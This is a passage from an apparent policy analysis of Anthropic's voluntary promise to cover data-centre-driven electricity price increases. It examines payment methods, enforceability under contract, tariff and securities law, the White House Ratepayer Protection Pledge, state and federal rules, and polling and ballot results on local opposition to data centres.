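Anthropic could also pay into a fund that a utility or state agency uses to insulate houses or help poor families with their bills. A fund is easier to run, and $365 million a year would do far more good if it went to a few hundred thousand struggling households than if everybody got 60 cents a month. But a fund would not cover the price increase for most of the people who paid it, and a family that received nothing could fairly say that Anthropic had not kept its promise.

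The third method is a special charge on the data centre's electricity bill. The state commission would set the charge and order the utility to credit the money to other customers. The charge fits Anthropic's plan to pay for grid upgrades through its monthly charges, and the utility could collect it without having to ask each year. It would work well in a state such as Georgia, where most of the price increase falls on one utility's customers. In PJM, it would not compensate customers of other utilities.

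With any of these methods, payments are easier to time for capacity than for energy. PJM publishes capacity prices before customers start paying them, so Anthropic could start its payments in the same month customers do. The data centres' effect on energy prices depends on the weather and on which plants break down, so an expert can estimate it only afterwards. For energy, Anthropic could pay a provisional amount each month and correct it at the end of the year, as utilities do with fuel costs.

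Anthropic has not said which of these methods it prefers. In February 2026, a headline in the business magazine Fast Company described Anthropic's plan as short on details. A limited search in early December found no published method for the estimate, no announced agreement with a utility to repay consumers and no record of a payment. A confidential agreement could still exist.

No Theseus site is known to have opened, so the lack of a payment for these sites proves little. But according to Global Data Center Hub, the first data centre under the Anthropic Direct programme began operating in 2026. If that site is in the United States and draws power from the grid without new generation to match its demand, Anthropic's February commitment to estimate and cover the site's effect on prices already applies.

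## What would make the promise binding

If Anthropic refused to pay for a price increase that a Theseus site had caused, the affected households would probably have no legal way to recover the money. In American law, a promise usually becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and households gave Anthropic nothing for this one. The form of the promise determines whether anyone could force Anthropic to pay.

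### From a press release to a law

| Form of promise | Who can enforce it | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Usually nobody | Bad publicity, and possibly legal action if the statement misled people |
| Signed voluntary pledge | Nobody in court, though the government and other signatories can apply pressure | Bad publicity and loss of political goodwill |
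| Contract with a utility or town | The utility or town that signed it | The other party can keep a deposit, claim damages or withhold later permits, depending on the terms |
| Tariff or law | The utility, the regulator and the courts | The company owes the unpaid charges and may face disconnection or a penalty |

The August promise is a company statement. Courts sometimes enforce such a promise if somebody lost money by reasonably relying on it. A county that rezoned farmland because Anthropic had promised to protect local bills might make this argument. A household would have a harder time, because it would have paid the same electricity bill whether or not it had heard of the promise. A judge might also find the promise too vague to enforce, because it is a single sentence with no method or dates.

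A signed pledge is more formal but not necessarily more enforceable. The best-known example is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which technology companies signed at the White House in March 2026. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* points out that the pledge is voluntary and does not appear in any statute or regulation, so the main pressure to comply is reputational and political. That pressure can be strong while a president cares about the subject and a company needs federal permits, but it may fade while the substations built for data centres are still in use.

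A party to a contract can sue if the other side breaks it. If a Theseus site's contract required an exit payment, the utility could take the money from a deposit or go to court. But households would still depend on the utility to act for them, and a utility that can recover its loss from other ratepayers has little reason to fight one of its largest customers. The two companies could also agree to change the terms. The secrecy that Martin and Peskoe found around special contracts would make either hard for outsiders to notice.

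A tariff is a schedule of prices and conditions that a regulator has approved for a class of customers. The utility must apply it to every customer who qualifies. The utility can disconnect a data centre that does not pay, and the regulator can order the utility to charge the approved price. Changing the tariff requires a new proceeding, in which consumer advocates can object. A statute is harder to change because the regulator has to follow it too.

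### Investors and consumer-protection officials

Anthropic repeated its commitment in the prospectus for its planned share sale, so securities law may also apply. A company selling shares must tell investors about anything important enough to affect their decision to buy. Perkins Coie says "material disclosure items" include the extra costs companies take on under the White House pledge and any obligation to pay for unused power. Anthropic's own promise could be just as important to investors, since in the earlier example a single 1,000-megawatt site would cost it $365 million a year.

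If Anthropic told investors that it would cover price increases but had no intention of doing so, or hid a large bill that it expected to pay, shareholders who lost money could sue. Any compensation would go to them, not to electricity customers. Shareholders also benefit when Anthropic pays customers less, because its shares are then worth more. Securities law therefore gives Anthropic a reason to describe the promise accurately, but not to carry it out generously.

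Consumer-protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general act against companies that deceive consumers, and some states also let individuals sue. But these laws mostly concern claims that influence what people buy, and a family near a Theseus site buys electricity from its utility and may never have bought anything from Anthropic. An attorney general could argue that Anthropic used the promise to attract customers for Claude or to win local approval, but would probably have to show that the promise was misleading when Anthropic made it. That would be hard to show if Anthropic had meant to pay and later changed its mind.

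### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump announced the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* on 4 March 2026, three weeks after Anthropic published its February commitments. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI as the seven signatories. The pledge's five commitments overlap with Anthropic's but differ in several places.

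| Subject | Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| New power | Companies will build, bring or buy power from new or additional plants and pay the full cost | Anthropic will work to add generation that matches its needs |
| Grid upgrades | Companies will pay for all new delivery equipment their sites require, including upgrades to the wider network | Anthropic will pay for all upgrades needed to connect its sites |
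| Unused power | Companies will negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the power | No commitment |
| Higher market prices for other customers | A general aim of protecting consumers, with no commitment to repay them | Anthropic will estimate and cover the increase |
| Shortages | Companies will offer their backup generators to the grid when possible | Anthropic is investing in ways to cut its peak use |
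| Communities | Companies will hire and train local people | Anthropic forecasts new jobs and promises water-efficient cooling and work with local leaders |

The pledge offers ratepayers more protection than Anthropic's promise if a data centre closes early. A company that kept the pledge would continue to pay for grid equipment after it stopped using electricity, whereas Anthropic would pay through its monthly bills, so its payments could end when it closed its account.

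Anthropic's promise is better for ratepayers than the pledge if a power plant opens late. Anthropic promised to estimate and cover the price increase that other users would face until the plant opens. A company that had signed only the pledge could pay in full for its own electricity and the new plant, but leave other customers paying the higher market price. The pledge's introduction says that companies will protect consumers from "price hikes", but none of its five commitments provides for repaying consumers.

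The pledge's wording on grid upgrades is also somewhat broader than Anthropic's. It covers network upgrades that a data centre requires, which could include regional lines that Anthropic's phrase "needed to interconnect" may leave out. The pledge's commitment on new power is weaker than it sounds. Perkins Coie notes that it doesn't define which plants count, so a company might include a restarted nuclear reactor or a plant already under construction when it signed the contract.

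### The July expansion and the missing names

On 23 July, the White House added governors, utilities and data-centre developers to the pledge. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, counted 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 developers. The list has since grown to more than 300 organisations. They cover roughly 80 per cent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, according to the White House web page that carries the list, *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*.

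The expansion was partly an answer to critics who doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge. On its page, the White House acknowledges their argument that technology companies do not set power prices, which depend on state regulators and on the buyers and sellers of electricity, but says that all of these groups have now made commitments.

That reply overstates what the governors can do. They pledged to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions", and a governor usually cannot tell a utility commission how to decide a case. Of the thirteen states in PJM's territory, only Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia have governors who signed. Virginia, which has the most data centres, is not among them. Neither are New Jersey and Maryland, whose residents pay part of the cost of Virginia's data centres. Utilities have more direct control over the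 contracts they sign, but they too signed a voluntary document, and *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* (Moon, 2026) described it as non-binding.

The pledge gets its force mainly from political pressure, and the president has not always treated it as a strict commitment. Trump has called it "PR help", according to the Associated Press report *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak, 2026). PPL, which owns utilities in Pennsylvania and Kentucky and joined the pledge in July, pointed to a firmer mechanism. Its chief executive said the company had been an early adopter of "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs", according to *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (White House, 2026).

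The copy of the White House list saved on 23 November 2026 did not include Anthropic, Theseus, Macquarie or GIC. Searches on 6 December found no later signature by Anthropic. Anthropic may have declined to sign, not yet decided or never been invited. Fluidstack and Riot Platforms, two of Anthropic's other data-centre partners, are also missing from the list.

But several companies that supply Anthropic with computing did sign. Amazon's pledge, for example, covers any new data centre it builds partly for Anthropic, which Anthropic's promise may not cover. The pledge may also affect companies that have not signed. Perkins Coie expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they decide who should pay for new equipment, so a utility could ask a Theseus site to accept the same terms.

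### What Microsoft and OpenAI promised in January

Microsoft and OpenAI had made their own promises before Anthropic did, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic promises to pay for electricity price increases* described Anthropic as following their example. In January 2026, Microsoft announced a five-part plan, *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, in which it said it would ask utilities and state commissions to set its electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. OpenAI followed on 20 January with a plan for the communities around Stargate, its data-centre programme, promising to pay its own way so that its sites would not raise local electricity prices.

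Microsoft's method more readily creates an enforceable obligation. If a commission sets a higher rate at Microsoft's request, Microsoft has to pay it even if its management later changes its mind. However, a state commission's rates cannot compensate customers in other states. Anthropic's promise to cover demand-driven price effects addresses that problem more explicitly, but relies on Anthropic to make the payments.

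### How Virginia and Ohio make large users pay

Virginia's regulator, the State Corporation Commission, ordered a large-load tariff in November 2025 for users that need 25 megawatts or more. Klaus and MacCarthy set out its main terms:

- The customer pays at least 85 per cent of its contracted transmission and distribution costs, even if it uses less power than it reserved.
- It pays at least 60 per cent of its generation costs on the same basis.
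- It signs a contract for at least 14 years.
- It provides financial security, which Klaus and MacCarthy put at millions of dollars per megawatt.

Suppose a data centre in Virginia reserves 1,000 megawatts. At full use, it would pay $100 million a year for the wires and $300 million for generation. Demand for AI then falls, and the data centre uses only 30 per cent of the power. If its charges fell in proportion, it would pay $120 million. Under the minimum charges, it pays $85 million for the wires and $180 million for generation, or $265 million in all. Without those minimums, the utility might try to collect the $145 million difference from its remaining customers.

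The minimum charges would reduce the stranded cost in the earlier example but would not remove it. The utility was recovering a $200 million upgrade at $10 million a year over 20 years when the user left after eight. Six years of the Virginia contract would remain. If the 85 per cent minimum applied to the upgrade, the user would pay another $51 million:

*remaining payments = 85 per cent × $10 million × 6 years = $51 million*

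That would leave $69 million of the outstanding $120 million unpaid, not counting the utility's return. A 20-year contract with a 100 per cent minimum would cover the shortfall, but it would cost a developer more.

The financial security is useful if Theseus sets up a separate company for each site, because that company might own little except a building that nobody wanted to rent. A utility that already held a deposit or bank guarantee could collect the money without proving that Anthropic or the investors owed it. For a 1,000-megawatt site, the security would be well over $1 billion. Security that large also discourages developers from reserving power for sites they may never build.

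Ohio relies more on early payment. According to Klaus and MacCarthy, the state's Public Utilities Commission requires large new customers to pay costs up front and reimburse the utility for all "build-out" costs. If a data centre had paid for the whole $200 million upgrade before construction, other customers would not have to cover any of it when the data centre closed. How well this protects them depends on which equipment counts as build-out. The AES contract in Ohio required immediate payment only for the site's own connection.

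These terms would apply to any Theseus site large enough to qualify, whatever Anthropic had promised, so they would make part of the promise binding in those states. But both tariffs deal with the utility's own costs, not with higher capacity prices across PJM. Even within a single utility, Virginia may need to adjust its rates further so that data centres pay the full cost they impose, according to Travis Kavulla, a former head of Montana's utility commission whom Klaus and MacCarthy quote.

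### What other states have tried

Other states have adopted only parts of this protection. Texas requires large users to pay the initial cost of their connection, but its legislature rejected a requirement for separate tariffs. A 2025 California law requires the state's utility commission to study whether data centres shift costs to other customers, but not to prevent it. Georgia legislators considered a bill to stop utilities from charging ordinary customers for data-centre costs, but did not pass it.

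In June 2026, Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro announced standards under which developers would pay the full cost of new generation built for their sites. His administration wants to make compliance a condition of the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which it expects to be worth more than $517 million a year by 2030–31. A developer that refused could still build, but would pay more tax. This would be easier to enforce than a promise to households, because the state could withhold the exemption.

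Klaus and MacCarthy report that by 20 February, legislators in 30 states had introduced more than 300 bills on data centres, including 18 that would require a separate rate class for large users. The results will probably vary a good deal between states, so nobody can know which parts of Anthropic's promise the law would already require until Theseus names its sites.

### The federal regulator's slow progress

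Only the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can change the rules of the markets that spread costs between states. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to set rules for connecting large users to the transmission system. The request drew more than 3,500 pages of public comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). State regulators objected that federal rules could intrude on their authority, although the department said it would leave retail sales and the location of power plants to the states, as the law firm White & Case explains.

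FERC chose a narrower course in June 2026, when it used six orders to tell the regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. The law firm Husch Blackwell identified five subjects in the orders, including cost transparency, which is meant to prevent large users from shifting costs onto existing transmission customers. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions itself if the operators failed to act, as quoted in Utility Dive's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

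PJM had meanwhile proposed a rule much closer to what Anthropic says it wants to do voluntarily. It would have cut power to large users without matching new generation when supplies ran short. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October, including this rule, which it found intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). For now, no PJM rule backs Anthropic's aim of matching its demand with new generation.

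FERC originally gave the grid operators 60 days to answer the June orders, but they answered on 16 November. PJM proposed to study new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and making costs more transparent, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. FERC still has to review these proposals. They may help it assign the cost of new transmission lines more accurately, but that would not repay households for a higher capacity price.

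### A House bill that asks states to consider rules

The House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act on 16 September by 417 votes to 3. The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, a 1978 law that Congress uses to make state commissions examine particular policies. Each state would have to consider standards under which data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, but could decide not to adopt them. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that the bill has no enforcement provision.

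States would have one year to begin considering the standards and two years to finish. If the bill became law in January 2027, a state could take until January 2029 to decide, and could then reject the standards. A data centre that takes 18 to 24 months to build could open before then under the old rules. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the bill was useful as a sign of support for what states were already doing, but that its direct effect would be more limited. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from analysts at ClearView Energy Partners.

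Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked a quick vote on the bill the next day. He wanted a mandatory law and offered his own bill, which would require AI companies and other large users to finance the grid equipment they need in return for reliable transmission service. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, blocked that bill. The Senate's Republican leader said any return to the House bill would depend on how quickly senators finished other business, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). A limited search in early December found no later Senate vote.

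Heinrich's bill would go further than Anthropic's promise in that a company could not withdraw from it. But its reported terms concern grid equipment and do not include repayment of higher market prices. Another Senate bill, from Adam Schiff of California, would offer large users priority for a grid connection if they met conditions similar to those of the pledge. For a company as short of computing as Anthropic, an earlier connection could be worth more than the cost of complying.

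### Whether to rely on promises or rules

Klaus and MacCarthy regard the pledge as a useful outline of a policy that states still need to write. They argue that its commitment to separate rates is essential because, unless a utility isolates the cost of serving data centres, other customers will end up paying it. Its commitment to pay for unused power addresses the risk that the AI boom ends before customers have paid for the equipment. But a company cannot put either commitment into effect alone, because a commission has to decide which costs belong to data centres and a utility has to bill them for those costs.

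Klaus and MacCarthy therefore want state legislatures to pass laws that set the policy and instruct commissions to carry it out. They suggest that the national association of utility commissioners or an independent body write a model tariff so that each state does not have to start from scratch. The companies' promises should make this politically easier, since it is awkward for a company to oppose a rule that requires what it has already promised. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all signed the pledge, give money to Brookings, which published the commentary. Klaus and MacCarthy say donations did not influence their conclusions.

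Disputes over the details continue despite agreement on the principle. A House committee unanimously approved the Ratepayer Protection Act after changing it, but the data-centre industry objected to the new version (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). One change limited the bill to computing facilities, which satisfied steelmakers and other large electricity users but left data centres as the only target.

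The main argument for voluntary promises is that companies can make them quickly. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs within about a month, and the White House pledge followed three weeks later. FERC had not settled its rules more than a year after the Energy Department's request. A company can put a promise into its next contract, while a commission has to take evidence, hear objections and defend its decision in court. If a Theseus site signs with a utility before the state has a large-load tariff, Anthropic's promise may be the only protection its neighbours have.

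A promise can also cover costs that no single regulator can assign. Neither Virginia's tariff nor the bills in Congress would make a data centre in Virginia repay a household in New Jersey for a higher capacity price. Anthropic could repay that household without waiting for thirteen states to agree. But households benefit only if Anthropic pays, and a company is most likely to abandon a voluntary promise when its revenue has fallen and its data centres are idle.

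Rules and promises can work together. A state could require payment for the costs its utilities can measure, while Anthropic voluntarily repaid the regional price increase until regulators found a way to charge for it. However, officials might treat the promise as a reason to postpone the rule. A commission that approved a weak contract because of Anthropic's promise to protect consumers would give up an enforceable right for a promise it could not enforce.

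### How Anthropic could bind itself

Anthropic could act under existing law. At each Theseus site, it could sign the utility's service contract itself, or guarantee the payments if Theseus signs. The contract could require minimum payments until the grid equipment is paid off. Anthropic and the utility could then ask the state commission to approve the terms publicly and forbid changes without the commission's consent. This would cover most of the local cost, and the commission would have the power to make the utility collect it.

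Covering the regional price increase would need a separate agreement, because the local utility has no duty to collect money for customers in other states. Anthropic could sign one with the public advocates who represent electricity customers in those states. The agreement would name an independent expert, set the method for estimating the increase and the payment dates, and send disputes to an arbitrator. An advocate that signed it could sue if Anthropic did not pay, so a household would not have to prove that a press release was a contract. The increase would still be difficult to estimate, but Anthropic could no longer choose the method after seeing how much it would owe.

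Where state law allows, a county could protect its own residents by making the promise a condition of planning approval or writing it into a development agreement. It could then refuse permits for later buildings on the campus if Anthropic or Theseus broke the terms. Counties and utilities can insist on these terms most easily before construction begins, while the developer still needs a permit and a grid connection.

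## Local opposition and whether the promise answers it

Many local governments now refuse permits for data centres instead of bargaining over terms. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates that at least $260 billion of planned American data centres fell through this year after sustained local opposition. Polls and election results suggest that higher electricity bills are only one of several grievances, so a promise like Anthropic's may win over fewer opponents than it could if bills were their main concern.

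### How residents stop a data centre

A data centre needs land with suitable zoning, the local rules on what owners may build where. If the site is farmland, the developer asks the county or town to rezone it or grant a special permit. A planning board usually holds a public hearing and advises the elected officials, who then vote. The developer also needs permits for construction and, if the site will have its own generators, for air pollution. A refusal at any of these stages can end the project.

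Community opposition stopped 16 data centre projects between July and September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025, according to a count by Relae, a climate-services company formerly called Carbon Direct (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Developers withdrew the other five. A long delay can make a developer give up, because its option to buy the land may expire or its tenant may rent elsewhere.

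Either side can also go to court. Neighbours might argue that a county rezoned the land without proper public notice, and a developer might argue that a refusal had no lawful basis. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reported that developers tired of losing had begun to fight back, with some success.

A moratorium is a temporary ban that gives officials time to write rules. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, found that some governments now impose one before any developer has applied. Its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres through 2031 because its water supply is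 limited. A promise about electricity bills can hardly influence officials who act before they know which company would use the site.

### Counting the cancelled and delayed projects

Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted more projects than that in the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

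| Period | Projects | Planned investment | Type of setback | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled | Klaus and MacCarthy |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | TechSpot |
| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped | McLaren |
| July–September 2026 | No figure | About $130 billion | Cancelled | Heatmap News |

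Data Center Watch's count of 75 projects included delays, while Relae's count of 16 covered only projects that had stopped, so the drop does not mean that opposition faded. The two estimates for July to September differ by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks even its larger figure is too low, since only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned spending.

These totals don't measure how much computing capacity the country has lost, because a delayed data centre may still open and a developer that loses in one county may build in the next. Some of the projects might also have failed for lack of power or money. But the risk to any one contested project is high. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled.

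### State bans and the November elections

By March 2026, legislators in 11 states had introduced bills for a temporary ban on data centres, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. Data Center Watch counted proposals from both parties in 14 states during the first quarter. Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium. Data Center Watch reports that the state came within one House vote of a ban.

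New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later signed an order banning construction of large data centres for a year, as Boak reported. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a pause in new grid connections. Two members of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, proposed a national moratorium explicitly to pause AI development. Klaus and MacCarthy gave the bill almost no chance of passing, but people who share its aim would not change their minds even if Anthropic paid for every price increase.

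On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and certain other developments.

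Seventeen of the 27 approved measures were full or partial bans, and three were six-month moratoriums. A few set conditions instead. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and has adopted enforceable standards for effects on the community. Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centres to give financial guarantees to receive certain tax incentives.

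These results don't represent the whole country. A measure usually reaches the ballot only where people already feel strongly about the issue, and 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio. Nine of the measures were non-binding.

Data centres were also an issue in elections for higher office. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after calling for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico won a Senate seat after proposing to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. The research group Good Jobs First projects that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion.

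The issue's effect on the vote is hard to measure. Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats nationwide, so their candidates in Texas would probably have done well anyway. In September, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

### The reasoning behind a promise to cover bills

The argument that such a promise will reduce opposition has four steps:

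1. People oppose data centres because they expect higher electricity bills.
2. The promise removes the increase.
3. People believe that the company will pay.
4. Opposition therefore falls far enough for projects to go ahead.

In February, Anthropic gave fairness as its reason for the promise, writing that AI companies "shouldn't leave American ratepayers to pick up the tab". But Klaus and MacCarthy think the companies that signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge clearly hoped to make it safer for politicians to support AI.

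Whether the promise would fully offset the price increase depends on how experts estimate the increase, who receives the money and whether anyone can make Anthropic pay. Even if Anthropic repaid the full increase, the promise would not answer local opposition if most opponents had other reasons for objecting or did not believe the offer.

### How much of the opposition is about bills

Between 2 and 18 March 2026, Gallup asked people whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Forty-eight per cent were strongly opposed and another 23 per cent somewhat opposed, while 27 per cent were in favour. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant.

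In April, Gallup asked people to give their reasons in their own words. The March survey covered 1,000 adults and the April survey covered 2,054 members of Gallup's panel, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (2026). The table shows the main reasons opponents gave, as reported by Jones and by Klaus and MacCarthy. Some people gave more than one reason.

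| Reason | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of resources, including water (18 per cent) and energy (18 per cent) | 50 per cent |
| Quality of life, such as more traffic | 22 per cent |
| Pollution, including noise | 16 per cent |
| Higher utility bills or energy costs | 15 per cent |
| Negative views of AI | 14 per cent |

Fifteen per cent of opponents is about 11 per cent of all adults. If Anthropic's promise changed all their minds, opposition would fall from 71 per cent to about 60 per cent. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some of these people also object to the noise or the water use.

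However, answers to an open question reflect what comes to mind first, so they can understate a concern that people would recognise if prompted. Some of the 18 per cent who cited energy use may have been thinking of their bills. If all of them were, and none had also mentioned costs, the two groups together would make up a third of opponents. Winning over all of them would still leave about 48 per cent of adults opposed, well above the 27 per cent in favour.

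Klaus and MacCarthy report that 35 per cent of Wisconsin voters in a February 2026 Marquette University Law School poll agreed that data-centre development "drives up the cost of electricity for everyone else". That is more than twice the share who raised the point unprompted with Gallup, although people can agree with the statement without it being their reason for opposing a data centre. In the Marquette poll, 70 per cent said the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits, up from 55 per cent six months earlier. At least half of that 70 per cent did not agree that data centres raise other people's bills.

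Gallup's March survey also found that 73 per cent of people who worried about whether energy would be available and affordable opposed a local data centre, compared with 65 per cent of those who did not. The gap was much wider for worry about the environment, with 78 per cent of those who worried opposed, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not. These comparisons can't prove what causes opposition, but they suggest that most of it would remain even if people stopped worrying about energy costs.

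In Virginia, the share of voters who would be "comfortable" with a new data centre in their community fell from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in 2026. Electricity prices rose sharply in that period, but developers also built many more data centres, and the question did not cover voters' reasons.

Bills do seem to matter more to the people who organise against data centres. An early Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists higher utility bills first among opponents' common themes, before water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. After the November votes, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) described anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) named electricity costs alongside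 local control and the speed of AI development.

Most of the money Anthropic repaid would go to people who have no vote on the data centre's permit. In the earlier PJM example, a 1,000-megawatt data centre cost other electricity users $365 million a year. Spread over thirteen states, that came to only about 60 cents a month for each household. Neighbours of the site would pay the same 60 cents and also live with the noise and construction traffic. The promise would matter more to neighbours where one utility's customers bear most of the cost, as in Georgia.

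Ohio and Florida offer a rough test of whether protecting ratepayers answers local opposition, because both states had already acted to protect them. Ohio's utility commission requires large new customers to pay for the equipment built for them, yet voters there favoured limits on data centres in all 21 contests. In May, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a law that he said would stop utilities passing data centres' energy costs on to households and small businesses. Six months later, voters in one Florida community approved a complete ban on data centres.

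Those voters may not have known about the protections, and Ohio's protections do not cover higher capacity prices, so some may still have voted out of concern about their electricity bills. But Anthropic's promise is voluntary, and even state-backed rules did not prevent defeat.

### Whether residents would believe Anthropic

Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), doubted that developers pay for grid improvements: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." The evidence on connection costs in PJM shows that she had good reason to doubt it. A company that promises to pay has to persuade people who have seen these costs passed on to consumers.

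Polls show little confidence in the authorities that might enforce such a promise, though they do not directly measure whether people would believe it. In a 2025 Ipsos survey cited by Klaus and MacCarthy, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July 2026 and found that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

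Even a family willing to believe Anthropic would find it hard to check whether the company had paid. In the earlier example, a monthly bill rose by $10, but a Theseus site caused only $2 of the increase. If Anthropic repaid the $2, the bill would still be $8 higher. The family could easily conclude that Anthropic had broken its promise, unless the utility listed the payment separately and explained the rest of the increase.

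Anthropic's promise can't reassure people at a public hearing if the developer won't name Anthropic as the tenant. Data Center Watch reports that non-disclosure agreements and undisclosed project terms have themselves become a source of complaint. Residents may not know that Anthropic would be the tenant. For *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors had to piece together the company's computing deals partly from other companies' filings, including a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf.

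Opposition continued to grow after the companies made their promises in early 2026. An Annenberg survey that ended in March found that 49 per cent of people opposed new data centres in their area, and the share had risen to 61 per cent by the summer. Annenberg's figures are lower than Gallup's, perhaps because the questions differed, but the 12-point rise is between two Annenberg surveys. Opposition might have grown even faster without the promises, which many people had probably never heard of.

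Google signed the White House pledge and later proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, Minnesota. The neighbouring city of Superior, Wisconsin, responded on 16 June with a one-year moratorium on similar projects. Google's signature did not prevent the moratorium, though the city's decision does not show what residents thought of the pledge.

### Memphis, New York and Texas

The best-known dispute at a site Anthropic uses is about air pollution. SpaceX's Colossus complex, in the Memphis area, runs partly on gas turbines. In June 2025, before Anthropic became a customer, lawyers for the civil-rights organisation NAACP gave notice that they would sue the operator for running turbines without air-pollution permits. Anthropic's promise does not apply to Colossus, and a payment for higher electricity prices would not give people living nearby the cleaner air and proper permits they wanted.

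Climate Power, a national campaign group, has since criticised Anthropic itself. Its statement, *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026), objected to the company's rental of Colossus and its reported purchase of $3.4 billion of gas generators. The group asked Anthropic to tell families what the generators would put into the air and how it would protect their health, and to spend the money on clean power. The statement refers to costs only in passing and does not mention Anthropic's promise.

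A data centre with its own gas plant puts less pressure on the grid and on other people's electricity bills, but its neighbours have to breathe the exhaust. TechSpot notes that plans for on-site gas generation can create additional opposition. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise on prices in a way that makes a site harder to approve.

In New York and Texas, Anthropic faces restrictions on data centres in general. Its Fluidstack sites in those states may have escaped the latest measures if they opened in 2026 as planned. A large new Theseus site in New York would probably have to wait for Hochul's ban to end. In Texas it would face a new governor, Hinojosa, who campaigned against the industry. "They are owned by the richest men in the world," she told voters, according to Boak. "We're all footing the bill. There are no rules." Anthropic's promise addresses her complaint about the bill,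 but not her complaints about ownership and the lack of rules.

No announced Theseus site exists yet, so residents have had no chance to accept or reject the August promise at a hearing.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In August 2026, Gizmodo cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would warn investors about a backlash against AI. When Anthropic filed the document in October, Heatmap quoted its warning that the business may face more scrutiny from local communities. The warning shows that, eight months after first promising to cover price increases, Anthropic considered local opposition important enough to tell investors about. It does not show that Anthropic expects to lose particular sites, because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

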